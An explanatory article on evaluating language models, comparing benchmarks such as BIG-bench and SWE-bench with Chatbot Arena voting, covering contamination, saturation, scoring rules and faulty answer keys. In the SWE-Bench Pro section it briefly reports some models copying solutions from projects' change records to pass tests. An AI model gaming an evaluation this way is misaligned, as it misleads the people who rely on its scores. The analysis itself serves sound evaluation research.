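# Task-collection benchmarks and human preference ratings as ways of evaluating language models

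## The two ways of evaluating a language model

A language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to text. Evaluating one means finding out how good its replies are, and people do this in two main ways. One is to give the model a task suite, a fixed collection of tasks that researchers chose and wrote, and have a program mark its replies against ground truth, the answers settled beforehand. BIG-bench, a 2022 suite of more than 200 tasks, is a standard example. The other is to let members of the public type any request, show them replies from two unnamed models side by side, and ask which is better. The best-known site for this opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena and is now called Arena. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) describes these as the two established approaches and adds an emerging third, in which an LLM judge, a large language model, takes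 the person's place.

A visitor to the Arena once entered a multiple-choice question asking what to call the change in plants between a form with one set of chromosomes and a form with two. GPT-4-Turbo, a model from OpenAI, replied only with the correct option, "an alternation of generations". Llama-2-13B-chat, a small model from Meta, gave the same answer and added two paragraphs on what the phrase means and why the other options are wrong. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng et al., 2024), the paper that describes how the site works, presents this battle (its term for an anonymous comparison) as one that either reply could reasonably win. Someone trying to get homework done will probably prefer the short reply, and someone revising for an exam the long one. An answer key would give both models one mark, but a vote can favour either model, depending on who is voting.

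The two methods can also contradict each other. Surge AI, a data-labelling company that is openly hostile to the Arena, published an Arena comparison of two replies about cake pans. One reply claimed that a 9-inch round pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, and the other correctly said that they differ. The voter chose the wrong reply. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117, so under any answer key the other reply would have won.

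One battle picked by a critic shows only that such a disagreement can happen. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) set out to produce it deliberately. They had GPT-4 write several answers to each of 40 general questions, some correct and some with planted errors, some about 100 words long and some about 50. Paid crowd workers compared the answers in pairs, and a panel of 20 experts judged a sample of the same pairs. Wu and Aji converted the choices into chess-style ratings centred on 1000. The crowd's choices gave long answers with several major factual errors a rating of 1025 and short correct answers 970, while the experts' choices gave them 892 and 1029. The crowd's preference was modest, since a 55-point gap amounts to roughly 58 wins in 100, counting ties as half. The crowd rated long correct answers higher still, at 1091, so accuracy did matter to them, but length outweighed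 it in this comparison.

The two methods disagree less than these cases suggest when results are averaged over many questions and many voters. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) found a correlation of 0.66 across 106 models between average preference on the Arena and an index of benchmark scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

### Two choices behind every evaluation

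BIG-bench and the Arena differ both in where their questions come from and in how replies are judged. Chiang and colleagues classify evaluations by these two properties. The questions may be fixed, or they may be live, with new ones continually arriving from some source. The replies may be judged against ground truth or by preference, which either a person expresses or an LLM judge approximates. All four combinations exist.

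| | Judged by ground truth | Judged by preference |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions | BIG-bench and other task suites | MT-Bench, AlpacaEval |
| Live questions | Programming contests such as Codeforces | The Arena |

MT-Bench is a set of fixed questions graded by preference. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, with 80 two-part questions in eight categories. One question asks the model to write a travel blog post about Hawaii and then rewrite it with every sentence starting with the letter A. There is no single correct blog post, so people or an LLM have to judge how good it is. The line between grading by preference and grading against a correct answer is not perfectly clean, though. Another MT-Bench question gives a cubic function and asks for its value at 2, which has one correct answer, 0.

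Codeforces is a website that holds regular programming contests. The problems are new, so a model finished before a contest cannot have been trained on them. Each submitted program either passes or fails the tests, so nobody needs to vote.

Anyone can easily test a new model on the same fixed questions, but those questions become outdated. Live questions stay current, but no one can rerun last month's Arena, and the questions come only from people who choose to take part. Chiang and colleagues expect these to be mostly hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying out new models, who are a poor sample of the people who use them at work.

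A more basic limitation of ground truth is that many requests have none. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, ran a version of the Arena for models that search the web and sorted about 24,000 conversations by what the user wanted. Only 19.3 percent of the prompts were factual lookups, though one would expect lookups to be common on such a service. The rest were requests for things like analysis, recommendations or guidance, for which it is hard to write an answer key.

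Preference ratings can be collected for any of these requests. But such rankings measure human preference and do not directly measure factual accuracy or technical capability, as Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) note in *What Wins a Vote?*, a study of the French government's voting site, Compar:IA. Whether that is a defect is disputed. On a conference poster, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues called human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric", and if the aim is to measure satisfaction, a vote does so about as directly as anything could. Miroyan and colleagues give a good argument for trusting the voter, which is that only the person who wrote the prompt knows what they were after. They do not, however, treat the preferred reply as the correct one. A vote is good evidence that a reply suited the person who asked for it, but much weaker evidence that the reply was true. The cake-pan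 voter, for example, knew what they had asked and still came away with a false belief about pans.

### How the two approaches arose

Researchers long measured progress in language processing with a separate data set for each task, such as judging whether a film review is positive or answering questions about a passage. In 2018, some of them combined several such tasks into GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), hoping to measure language ability more generally. Its creators thought that solving it was "beyond the capability of current transfer learning methods". *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) recounts that the best models had left little room for improvement on it within a year. A harder successor, SuperGLUE, followed in 2019, and when *Dynabench* was written, models ranked above humans on its leaderboard.

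Yet the same generation of models still failed at simple things. Adding a single sentence to a passage could make a question-answering system give a wrong answer. Kiela and colleagues concluded that the tests contained accidental patterns that made them easier than they looked, and proposed having people write new questions to fool a live model. Much of the field instead built broader benchmarks, reasoning that a model that might learn the quirks of nine tasks was unlikely to learn those of two hundred. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding, 2020) collected multiple-choice exam questions from 57 subjects, and two other broad suites, BIG-bench and HELM, followed in 2022.

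Developers then began to train language models further on conversations and human ratings, which turned programs that continue text into assistants that follow instructions. Users strongly preferred the assistants, but according to Zheng and colleagues, scores on the MMLU and HELM suites could not effectively distinguish the tuned models from their base models.

"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" illustrates the problem with an MMLU question about what happens when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds. LLaMA-13B, a base model, and Vicuna-13B, a version of it tuned on conversations, both answered that the money supply increases. A follow-up that is not in MMLU asked for three examples of how this affects daily life. LLaMA-13B repeated variations on its first sentence, while Vicuna-13B explained the effects on interest rates, inflation and employment. A fixed answer key would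 not work for the follow-up, because many different sets of three examples would be acceptable. Counting the words a reply shares with a reference answer would not help much either.

The team behind Vicuna first used GPT-4 to grade replies, but LMArena later explained that this pipeline did not provide ratings that could scale up and take in new models as they appeared. The team therefore asked the public to vote on replies instead. Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) announced the voting site in a blog post on 3 May 2023, with a first leaderboard that applied a rating system from chess to about a week of votes. In a battle, the visitor can keep chatting with two unnamed models until one seems better, and can also press "tie" or "both are bad". The site shows the models' names only after the vote. By January 2024 it had collected about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 people.

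### Terms for judging an evaluation

Arguments about both methods draw on the same few concepts, several of which are much older than language models.

*Reliability* is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. When Chiang and colleagues had two experts independently judge the same battles, the experts agreed on 90 percent for one pair of models and 79 percent for another, so even a single careful vote is somewhat noisy. Ordinary voters agreed with the experts 73 to 83 percent of the time. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the experts' disagreement to prompts with no right answer, and most of the extra disagreement among ordinary voters to mistakes and overlooked factual errors. Averaging thousands of votes will remove the first kind of noise, but not the second if the errors all favor the same side.

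*Construct validity* is the degree to which a score measures the ability that people take it to measure. In *Benchmarks as Microscopes*, Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) point out that a studious scholar and a printed answer key would both get 100 percent on an exam, though only the scholar knows the material. The answer key would get the same score every time, so a score can be perfectly reliable without being valid. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), which reviewed 445 articles on language model benchmarks, warns that weak links between a task and the ability it is meant to measure lead to poorly supported claims and misdirected research.

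*Contamination* is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. If someone posts a test online and a developer later trains a model on that page, the model may recite an answer it could not have worked out. *Programming with Data* (2026) calls the problem pervasive for fixed tests because they circulate so widely.

*Saturation* occurs when the best models score so high on a test that it no longer separates them. If five leading models each get between 196 and 198 questions right out of 200, a couple of lucky guesses could reorder them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) notes that if the test was valid, saturation may simply be good news, because the models can now do the task.

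*Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure that becomes a target stops measuring well. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a work by AI sceptics, quotes an investigation of the Arena which found that some companies had privately tested many variants of a model there and published only the best-scoring one. This can inflate scores even if no questions leak, because some variants score well through luck or a knack for pleasing voters. Developers can inflate scores on task suites in the same way.

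### What the result is for

How much these weaknesses matter depends on the decision being made. Someone choosing a model for a product needs to know how it will behave in that product, and a general score of either kind may be of little help. Saxon and colleagues discuss Air Canada, which had to pay a passenger a bereavement discount that did not exist because its customer-service chatbot had promised it. They presume that the chatbot used a GPT model. GPT-3.5 had excellent scores on many general tests at the time, but none of them covered Air Canada's refund policy. Trying to get the chatbot to break each rule in that policy would have been a far better test.

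Measuring progress over the years requires a standard that stays the same. A task suite keeps the same questions, but models eventually score so close to the maximum that it can't measure further improvement. Human preference votes don't have the same limit, since people can choose the better of two replies however good both are, but the voters change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) argues that the Arena's voters have raised their standards. The site is well suited to studying this because many of its models are fixed versions that a changing public has judged for months, so a harsher verdict on one of them cannot be due to a change in the model.

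A single total score from either method is of almost no use to a developer looking for faults, who needs the individual results. With a task suite, the developer can read through the failed items. A preference vote records only the conversation and the user's choice, without a reason, but sorting the prompts by topic recovers some of the missing information. Chiang and colleagues took 30 Arena prompts from each of several topics and had an LLM judge compare GPT-4 with the open model Llama-2-70b-chat. GPT-4 won 97 percent of the time on programming games in Python but only 53 percent on film recommendations, which gives Llama's developers a fairly clear idea of where to look for faults.

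The Arena is least useful for evaluating safety. Its creators acknowledge that their study assessed helpfulness and overlooked safety, and they call for a parallel mechanism to cover it. A person who asks for something dangerous may well vote for the model that supplies it. Some benchmarks do address safety, such as ToxicChat, which tests the detection of toxic content in conversations. But average scores are a poor guide to safety, whether they come from benchmarks or human votes, because a model that gives disastrous advice once in ten thousand conversations could still top both kinds of leaderboard. Kiela and colleagues argue that in critical systems the worst case matters much more than the average one.

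## Assembling a task suite and scoring it

A task suite's average score depends on what its makers decide before they test any model. They gather tasks, set the answer format, measure how well people do, choose a marking rule and decide how to combine the marks into one number. BIG-bench illustrates these steps well because researchers have rebuilt it twice and some of the earlier choices turned out badly.

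### Gathering the tasks

BIG-bench (Beyond the Imitation Game Benchmark) was built from open contributions. Kearns (2026) reports in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that 450 authors from 132 institutions supplied 204 tasks, ranging from physics problems and logic puzzles to tests of social bias. An open call brings in tasks that a single team might not think of, but their sizes and formats vary widely.

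Later in 2022 another team cut the collection down to a subset called BIG-Bench Hard. Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023) list the team's selection rules in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*. The team dropped any task that had more than three subtasks, had fewer than 103 examples or lacked scores from human raters. It then dropped tasks that couldn't be scored by multiple choice or an exact match with the correct answer, and finally those on which the best published model already beat the average human rater. That left 23 tasks. The team kept at most 250 questions per subtask, for a total of 6,511.

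The minimum of 103 examples limits how much chance can affect a score. If a model answers about half the questions correctly, the typical chance error in its score is about 5 points with 103 questions and about 3 points with 250.

The rule about marking excludes most of what people ask for on the Arena, since a program can't check a travel blog post against an answer key. The rule about human raters makes BIG-Bench Hard a collection of tasks that the models of 2022 did badly, so scores at launch were low partly because of how the tasks were selected. Some tasks may have been included only because the best model had an unlucky run on them, and those would have looked easier on a second try even if models hadn't improved.

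*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi et al., 2025) reports that the suite had become too easy for the best models, which scored above 90 percent on it, and that some of those points were easy to earn. Eight of the 23 tasks have only two possible answers, and others can be solved with shortcuts. One task gives the model drawing code and asks what shape it draws. Each L command draws a straight line, so a model can learn that three L commands mean a triangle without working out where the lines go. The inputs are also short, so the suite hardly tests whether a model can keep track of a long text.

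Kazemi and colleagues replaced each of the 23 tasks with a harder one that tests a similar skill. For example, the old suite gave two nearly identical sentences and asked which one was sarcastic, while the new one shows three posts with replies and gives credit only if the model classifies all three replies correctly. Inspect Evals' *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, a ready-to-run version of the test, has 4,520 questions in its full edition and 460 in a mini edition, which has 20 from each task. The mini edition is reasonable for getting an overall score with less computation, with a chance error of around 2 points. It is nearly useless for identifying a model's weak tasks, because the error on 20 questions is about 11 points.

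The team kept making each new task harder until two reference models both scored below 70 percent on it. This is a sensible way to avoid publishing a test that is already too easy, but it defines difficulty by what those two models get wrong, which probably makes them look somewhat worse than other models of equal ability. A model can also fail a question because the question is faulty, and a rule based only on scores can't distinguish faulty questions from hard ones.

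There is some evidence that this happened. *BIG-bench Extra Hard Commonsense Tasks*, a critique on New York University's computer science site, finds flaws in all of the first five questions of a task on working out whom a pronoun refers to. In one of them, an undergraduate and a scientist visit "the lab that needed an assistant", and someone is hired on the spot. Every option except "ambiguous" states that the scientist or the student needed an assistant, but the sentence says that the lab did. Another task asks for the funniest of ten captions to a *New Yorker* cartoon. The critic's own choices matched the key on one cartoon out of five. Five questions per task can't show how common such faults are across all 4,520 questions, and Kazemi and colleagues did vet their problems. Still, the caption task looks like a preference judgement scored against an answer key, so a wrong answer may only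 reflect a different sense of humour.

### Fixing the answer format

A program has to find the model's answer before it can mark it. One of the two common ways to do this is to compare the probabilities that the model assigns to a set of options and count the most probable one as its answer. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that tested 4,576 open models on BIG-Bench Hard and five other benchmarks, used this method for all its BIG-Bench Hard tasks, which it presented as multiple choice. As Kearns points out, this method always produces an answer. However, the model can't write out its reasoning first, and the Leaderboard's creators closed the ranking in March 2025 partly because models had become much better at reasoning.

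The alternative is to let the model write freely and have a program extract the final answer from the text. This gives a reasoning model room to work, but the score then depends partly on whether the model gives its answer in the expected format. *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* (2026) reran BIG-Bench Extra Hard with Llama-3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, and could extract no answer from 42.9 percent of its outputs. The model's accuracy was 7.9 percent, or about 14 percent counting only the outputs with a readable answer. Both figures are correct, but the lower one understates the model's reasoning ability if it is read as a measure of reasoning alone. An evaluator should publish the extraction failures next to the score and read a sample of them, because the fault may lie in the extraction program rather than the model.

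Evaluators also have to decide what the model sees before the question. BIG-Bench Hard includes three handwritten examples per task that show the model how to reason to the answer. Schaeffer and colleagues found mistakes in the examples for at least three tasks. In one arithmetic example, −41 became −61 partway through a line, but the line still ended with the correct product, 123. The benchmark's creators confirmed the errors.

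Schaeffer and colleagues then rewrote the examples so that the reasoning steps were nonsense but the final answers stayed correct, and gave them to Codex, an OpenAI model trained heavily on program code. Averaged over the tasks, Codex did nearly as well with nonsense examples as with valid ones, and better with either than when it had to answer directly. They tested only one model, which is now old. Still, the result is a good reason to use the same examples for every model in a comparison, because examples can change a score for reasons nobody has identified. A program that marks only the last line also gives full credit to a correct answer reached by bad reasoning.

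### Setting a human baseline

A score of 60 percent is hard to interpret without knowing how people do on the same questions. BIG-bench had experts work on its tasks, both to check the problems and to provide a human score for comparison. Some tasks evidently ended up without usable human scores, since BIG-Bench Hard had a rule for excluding them. The suite's preferred metric ran from 0 (poor performance) to 100 (very good), and *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that human experts could expect to score close to 100. The best models of 2022 averaged below 20. The team behind BIG-Bench Hard picked its 23 tasks because no model could beat the average human rater on them, but soon afterwards GPT-4 matched or beat the human score on 17.

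A human baseline depends on which people take the test. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. According to CodeSOTA, a site that collects benchmark results, people with doctorates score about 65 percent in their own field, and experts from other fields score about 34 percent. A model that scores 50 percent would therefore be above one human baseline and below the other. By April 2026, several models had passed 89 percent, well above both. For BIG-Bench Hard, the average rater's score is a lower baseline than the best rater's, and probably a much lower one on tasks where careless people make slips, such as following a long list of swaps. A baseline is only usable if it comes with a description of who took the test, how long they had and whether they could look things up.

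Evaluators can also use a human baseline to check the answer key, which may be its most valuable use now that models outscore people on so many tests. If twenty competent readers of English cannot agree on who needed the assistant, the question is bad. Evaluators can find this out for a few hours' pay, before scoring any model on the question.

### Choosing a metric

Most suites use accuracy, the share of questions that the model answers correctly. Its weakness is that a model can earn points by guessing, more on some tasks than on others. Kearns lists the number of answer options for 19 of the BIG-Bench Hard tasks, and it ranges from 2 to 19. Random guessing would score 50 percent on the task about sarcasm, 9 percent on the one about shapes, and about 30 percent on average. A raw average score of 40 percent across these tasks is therefore only about 10 points better than guessing.

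The Open LLM Leaderboard corrected for this by rescaling each task so that guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 100:

rescaled score = 100 × (accuracy − guessing score) / (100 − guessing score)

Rescaling to correct for guessing turns an accuracy of 60 percent into 20 on a task with two options and 56 on a task with eleven. The procedure seems easy to reproduce. *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026) applied it to one seven-billion-parameter model with two different programs and got 34.98 and 35.01, against an official figure of 34.89. Rescaling does not correct for some tasks being harder than others, though. In earlier work with the Leaderboard's data, Kearns found that which task a question came from still made a significant difference to the score after rescaling.

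BIG-Bench Extra Hard's sarcasm task groups questions in threes to reduce the points a model can get by luck, which cuts the guessing score from 50 percent to 12.5 percent. *BIG-bench Extra Hard Commonsense Tasks* objects that this gains nothing, because the new score is the cube of the old one plus some noise. That is roughly right if a model's mistakes are independent. A model that judges 88 percent of single replies correctly would then get about 68 percent of the triples right. The grouping leaves the ranking of models unchanged and brings the score under the 70 percent limit without testing any new skill.

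Schools and universities have used other marking rules for decades, and *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) tried six of them on 31 language models. Negative marking lets the model abstain without penalty and subtracts a fraction of a point for a wrong answer. With four options the penalty is a third of a point, so random guessing, which is right a quarter of the time, scores zero on average. Under answer until correct, the model is told when it is wrong and tries again, earning full marks for a correct first attempt, two thirds for a second and one third for a third. Under elimination scoring, the model identifies wrong options and gets credit for each one it rules out, but gets nothing if it rules out the correct answer.

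Negative marking ranked the models much as plain accuracy did. Elimination and answer-until-correct scoring changed the ranking more than rewording the instructions did, which suggests that they measure something accuracy misses. Abstentions under negative marking were still informative, since strong GPT-5 models hardly ever declined to answer, while Command-R+, an older model from Cohere, often did. By changing the prompt and the marking rule, an evaluator can use the same questions to measure how a model does on its second attempt, which would be useful to someone building a tutor that has to respond to corrections.

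### Combining the task scores

The last step combines many task scores into one, and it can determine which model ranks first. Suppose we test two models on a suite of three tasks.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 90 | 10 | 63 | 25 |
| Model B | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The arithmetic mean adds the scores and divides by three. The harmonic mean divides three by the sum of the reciprocals, which for Model A is 3 / (1/90 + 1/90 + 1/10), or about 25. Low scores have large reciprocals, so one bad task lowers the harmonic mean a lot, and good scores on the other tasks barely raise it. Model A comes out ahead on the arithmetic mean but far behind on the harmonic mean.

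Kazemi and colleagues chose the harmonic mean for BIG-Bench Extra Hard, which reverses the order of two models in their launch results. DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length, answered 34.9 percent of all the questions correctly, while Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general-purpose model from Google, answered 23.9 percent. But R1's harmonic mean was 6.8 and Flash's was 9.8. R1 must have done very poorly on a few tasks to have the lower harmonic mean.

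A score of zero on any task would leave the harmonic mean undefined, so Kazemi and colleagues add 1 to every task score before calculating it. The adjusted mean is still extremely sensitive to the lowest scores. A model that scores 90, 90 and 0 on three tasks has an adjusted harmonic mean of 2.9. Raising one of the 90s to 95 leaves it at 2.9, but raising the 0 to 5, which takes ten more correct answers on a task of 200 questions, lifts it to 15.9. If the model had answered those ten questions correctly but the extraction program could not read its answers, a formatting problem would have lowered its score from 15.9 to 2.9.

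The harmonic mean is a reasonable choice for someone who will use one model for everything and needs it to do no task badly. For someone who knows what the model will be doing, an arithmetic mean weighted by how often each kind of task comes up is more useful and much steadier. An evaluator can also weight tasks by accident. The Leaderboard averaged over 24 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, but six of these were versions of just two puzzles, tracking swapped objects and putting things in order, each in three sizes, so those two puzzles made up a quarter of the score. Whichever mean the evaluator picks, publishing the separate task scores lets readers calculate their own average.

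Published scores can also mislead when they don't specify which average they use. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*, the model card for a family of open models, reports scores on BIG-Bench Extra Hard without naming the average. It gives 19.3 percent for an older model, Gemma 3 27B. Kazemi and colleagues had measured that model at 18.8 percent when every question counted equally and at 4.9 percent by the harmonic mean, so the card almost certainly counts questions equally. A reader who compared its scores with the harmonic means from the benchmark's launch would mistake the change in averaging for progress.

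### How fast suites saturate

Progress is still large on the like-for-like measure. When BIG-Bench Extra Hard came out in February 2025, the best reasoning model got 54.2 percent of the questions right. According to the Gemma 4 card, the 31-billion-parameter version scores 74.4 percent, and a 12-billion-parameter version, which Google suggests running on consumer graphics cards and workstations, scores 53.0 percent. In early April 2026, the independent tester Artificial Analysis (2026) placed the 31-billion version slightly behind another open model of similar size on its overall index. The strongest models of late 2026 very likely score higher on BIG-Bench Extra Hard. Descriptions of the test are out of date. In September 2026, *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* still described even the strongest reasoning models as getting only modest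 scores on it.

Models have saturated other suites faster. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5 percent. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6 percent on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!", and Epoch declared the tier saturated. Scores have also risen quickly on the ARC-AGI tests, a series of abstract puzzles. Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Pro* page gives scores on the second test of 5 percent for a Google model of June 2025 and 31 percent for its successor that November, and lists a current record of 96 percent. On the first test, ARC Prize's *Results* page for November 2026 shows the top models of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all at 98.5 percent.

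A suite stops being useful for ranking models well before their scores become identical. On 4,520 questions, two models that both score around 75 percent need to differ by nearly 2 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and smaller suites need wider gaps. *HyperLogic* (2026), which introduces a Chinese logical reasoning test, compared three frontier models on seven existing reasoning benchmarks and found them within 3 points of each other on five. Its own easier questions didn't separate models any better, with seven models scoring between 83.9 and 89.8 percent. On a harder set built from those questions, the same seven scored between 44.6 and 77.6 percent. Rebuilding a suite therefore restores its ability to rank models, but at FrontierMath's pace the makers should expect to do it again in about a year.

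Saturation also depends on which models are being compared. The five sizes of Gemma 4 score from 21.9 to 74.4 percent on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, so the suite separates them easily and can still help someone choose a model small enough for a phone. Its scores also correlated at 0.75 with human ratings of ten models in *RSI Arena* (2026). For small models, contamination is a bigger concern than saturation, because the questions and answers have been public since February 2025.

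## Checking what a suite score still shows

### Contamination

The BIG-bench team expected its questions to end up among the web pages that developers collect as training data, so it put a canary string, a long random code found nowhere else, into the task files. The team also wanted people who discussed the benchmark online to include the string. Developers can then remove the questions by deleting every document that contains it. According to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, a forum post, the canary strings of many later benchmarks include the BIG-bench string so that the same filter will catch them.

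The canary string also works as a test, because a model that can reproduce it was almost certainly trained on it. GPT-4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can all do so. But some documents containing the string are blog posts with no test questions, so reproducing the tasks themselves is better evidence that a model was trained on them. jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) quotes a check of 19 BIG-bench tasks in which GPT-4-base, the version of GPT-4 without assistant training, perfectly recalled large portions of the code for four.

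A model that can't produce a benchmark's canary string may still have seen the questions, since people often copy questions without the string. Google ignores canary strings and filters out text that contains known benchmark questions. In a reply to the forum post, a commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini argues that filtering is the stronger method but would use both. Rewording is harder to catch, and *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that even after a developer has removed every exact copy, paraphrases, fragments of solutions and online discussions can still lead a model to the answer.

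Evaluators can also try to get a model to recite test items. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes trying this on a suite of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. Each problem gives the model a bug report and the project's code, and hidden tests check the model's fix. For each problem, GPT-5 had 15 turns to elicit details from three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three reproduced the original human fix or exact details of the problem text for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only its identification number. OpenAI published examples but no count, so the exercise shows that contamination exists but not how many points it adds.

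A similar test hides part of a question, such as an answer option, and asks the model to fill it in. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) ran this test on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three guessed correctly much less often on newly generated questions than on existing benchmarks. They still guessed some of the new ones correctly, probably by following a pattern in the options, so a correct guess on one question proves little without new questions for comparison.

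To estimate how many points contamination adds, an evaluator has to write new questions of the same kind and see how much worse the model does on them. *Measuring what Matters* notes that models did significantly worse on new questions resembling GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems, and says contamination is the likely cause. The new questions might also be harder. To check, the evaluator can give both sets to models trained before the old questions came out. Those models can't have memorised either set, so if they do worse on the new questions too, the new questions are harder.

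Release dates allow a similar comparison without writing new questions. *A Natural Experiment on LLM Data Contamination in Code Generation* compares GPT models' results on problems released before and after their training data ends, including problems from Codeforces. A sudden fall in results at that date is hard to attribute to difficulty, especially if it comes at a different date for another model. According to *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024), OpenAI reported a leading result for GPT-4 on Codeforces problems and said there was no contamination, a claim that later tests contradicted. Developers are in the best position to measure the overlap between training and test data, since outsiders usually can't search the training data.

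Rewording the old questions takes less work than writing new ones, but a drop in score is harder to interpret. Kearns cites several studies in which paraphrasing a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, greatly changed models' scores. The models could have memorised the original questions, or they could be sensitive to wording in general. If the evaluator also rewords some questions that the model can't have seen, and the score drops just as much on those, memorisation is probably not the reason.

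A model that does equally well on new questions may still have an inflated score. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports that models trained further on reworded copies of benchmark questions, in about the proportions that occur naturally, improved on other questions from the same benchmark but not on related benchmarks. The models had apparently learned that particular test, which new questions in the same style would not reveal. An evaluator should therefore also compare the score with results on a different test of the same ability. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) proposes comparing results across benchmarks to detect scores that become inflated after a benchmark's release.

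Old suites can still be useful despite contamination. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) estimates the difficulty of MMLU questions separately from 99 early models, such as Llama-2, and 606 later ones. The two sets of estimates correlate at 0.83, and noise alone would limit the correlation to 0.97. If the later models had memorised scattered questions, those questions would have become easier relative to the others and lowered the correlation. Memorisation that made every question easier by a similar amount would not lower it, so the result is better evidence about which questions are hard than about how high the scores should be.

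### Wrong answer keys

*What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* re-examined the answer key for 5,984 MMLU questions and flagged 374 of them, or 6.25 percent, as errors. The rate was 4.7 percent in science and mathematics and 7.0 percent in other subjects.

A perfect model that lost the mark on every flagged question would score about 94 percent. This limit hardly matters when comparing models that score 60 and 75 percent. But according to *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026), frontier models consistently score above 90 percent on MMLU, and at that level most of the marks they still miss may be due to errors in the answer key. A model that scores well above 94 percent may even have memorised wrong answers.

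Programming suites also have answer keys, which are tests that a correct program should pass. OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. They found serious faults in 59.4 percent. In about a third of the 138, the tests required details that the problem never mentioned. In one problem, the program has to read Python's type hints, but the tests fail any solution that lacks a function called "get_annotation". In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for extra features. One bug report describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also cover two others.

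The 59.4 percent figure applies only to problems that a strong model found hard, where you would expect faults to be more common. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the full suite. That is still a lot, because the best published score was 80.9 percent, leaving only about 95 problems unsolved.

In February 2026 OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. Within months it had audited that suite too and withdrawn the recommendation, as its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public problems as suspicious. A review by AI agents, with a final human judgement, then classed 200 problems (27 percent of the suite) as broken. A separate review by engineers, five to a problem, classed 249 (34 percent) as broken.

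The best model had passed 80.3 percent of the 731 problems and failed about 144, so it must have passed at least 56 of the 200 broken ones. Some tests were lenient enough to accept incomplete fixes, and a model may sometimes guess an unstated requirement. Copying is another possible explanation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the suite after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. An audit of only failed items would miss all of these undeserved passes, so the sample should include items that models got right.

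OpenAI has an interest in how people judge these suites, since its own models compete on them. But an independent programmer who audited all of SWE-Bench Pro concluded, in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, that 15 to 24 percent of the cases were unsolvable. The maintainers did not reply to the report. Anyone who doubts either audit can download the problems and check them, which is one of the best arguments for fixed public suites. An evaluator can also drop the faulty items and rescore old results without running the models again, if someone saved the results for each item.

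### Refreshed and private test sets

LiveBench adds new problems every month from recent mathematics, programming and reasoning challenges to guard against contamination, so scores from March and September come from different questions. To compare the models fairly, the evaluator has to run the older model again on the newer questions, which costs money and becomes impossible once the developer has withdrawn that model.

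The alternative is to keep the questions secret. OpenAI argues for more privately written tests, such as its own GDPval, in which professionals write the tasks and trained reviewers grade the results. It calls this "resource-intensive, but increasingly necessary". A public suite with automatic marking costs far less to run, and a university group can use it on the same terms as a large company.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the test. If SWE-Bench Pro had been entirely private, the independent programmer could not have audited it, and only its owners could have found the broken problems. Readers would also have to trust the owners to give every developer the same access and not to pick questions that suited a favoured model, and that trust is harder to justify when the owners sell models themselves.

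Private questions may not stay private. An evaluator testing a model that runs on its developer's computers has to send the questions there, and *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* warns that the developer may store them and use them in later training. Even if no questions leak, developers who see their score after each attempt can keep the changes that raise it. Saxon and colleagues cite evidence that models also overfit hidden test sets if the questions never change.

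A reasonable compromise is to publish most of the questions and hold back a random sample, as *Measuring what Matters* recommends for GSM8K. People can then audit the public questions and use the hidden ones to test for contamination. A random split should make the two parts about equally hard, so a model that does much better on the public part has probably seen it. When the owners replace the hidden questions, they can publish the old ones so that outsiders can at least check the answer key afterwards.

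### Construct validity

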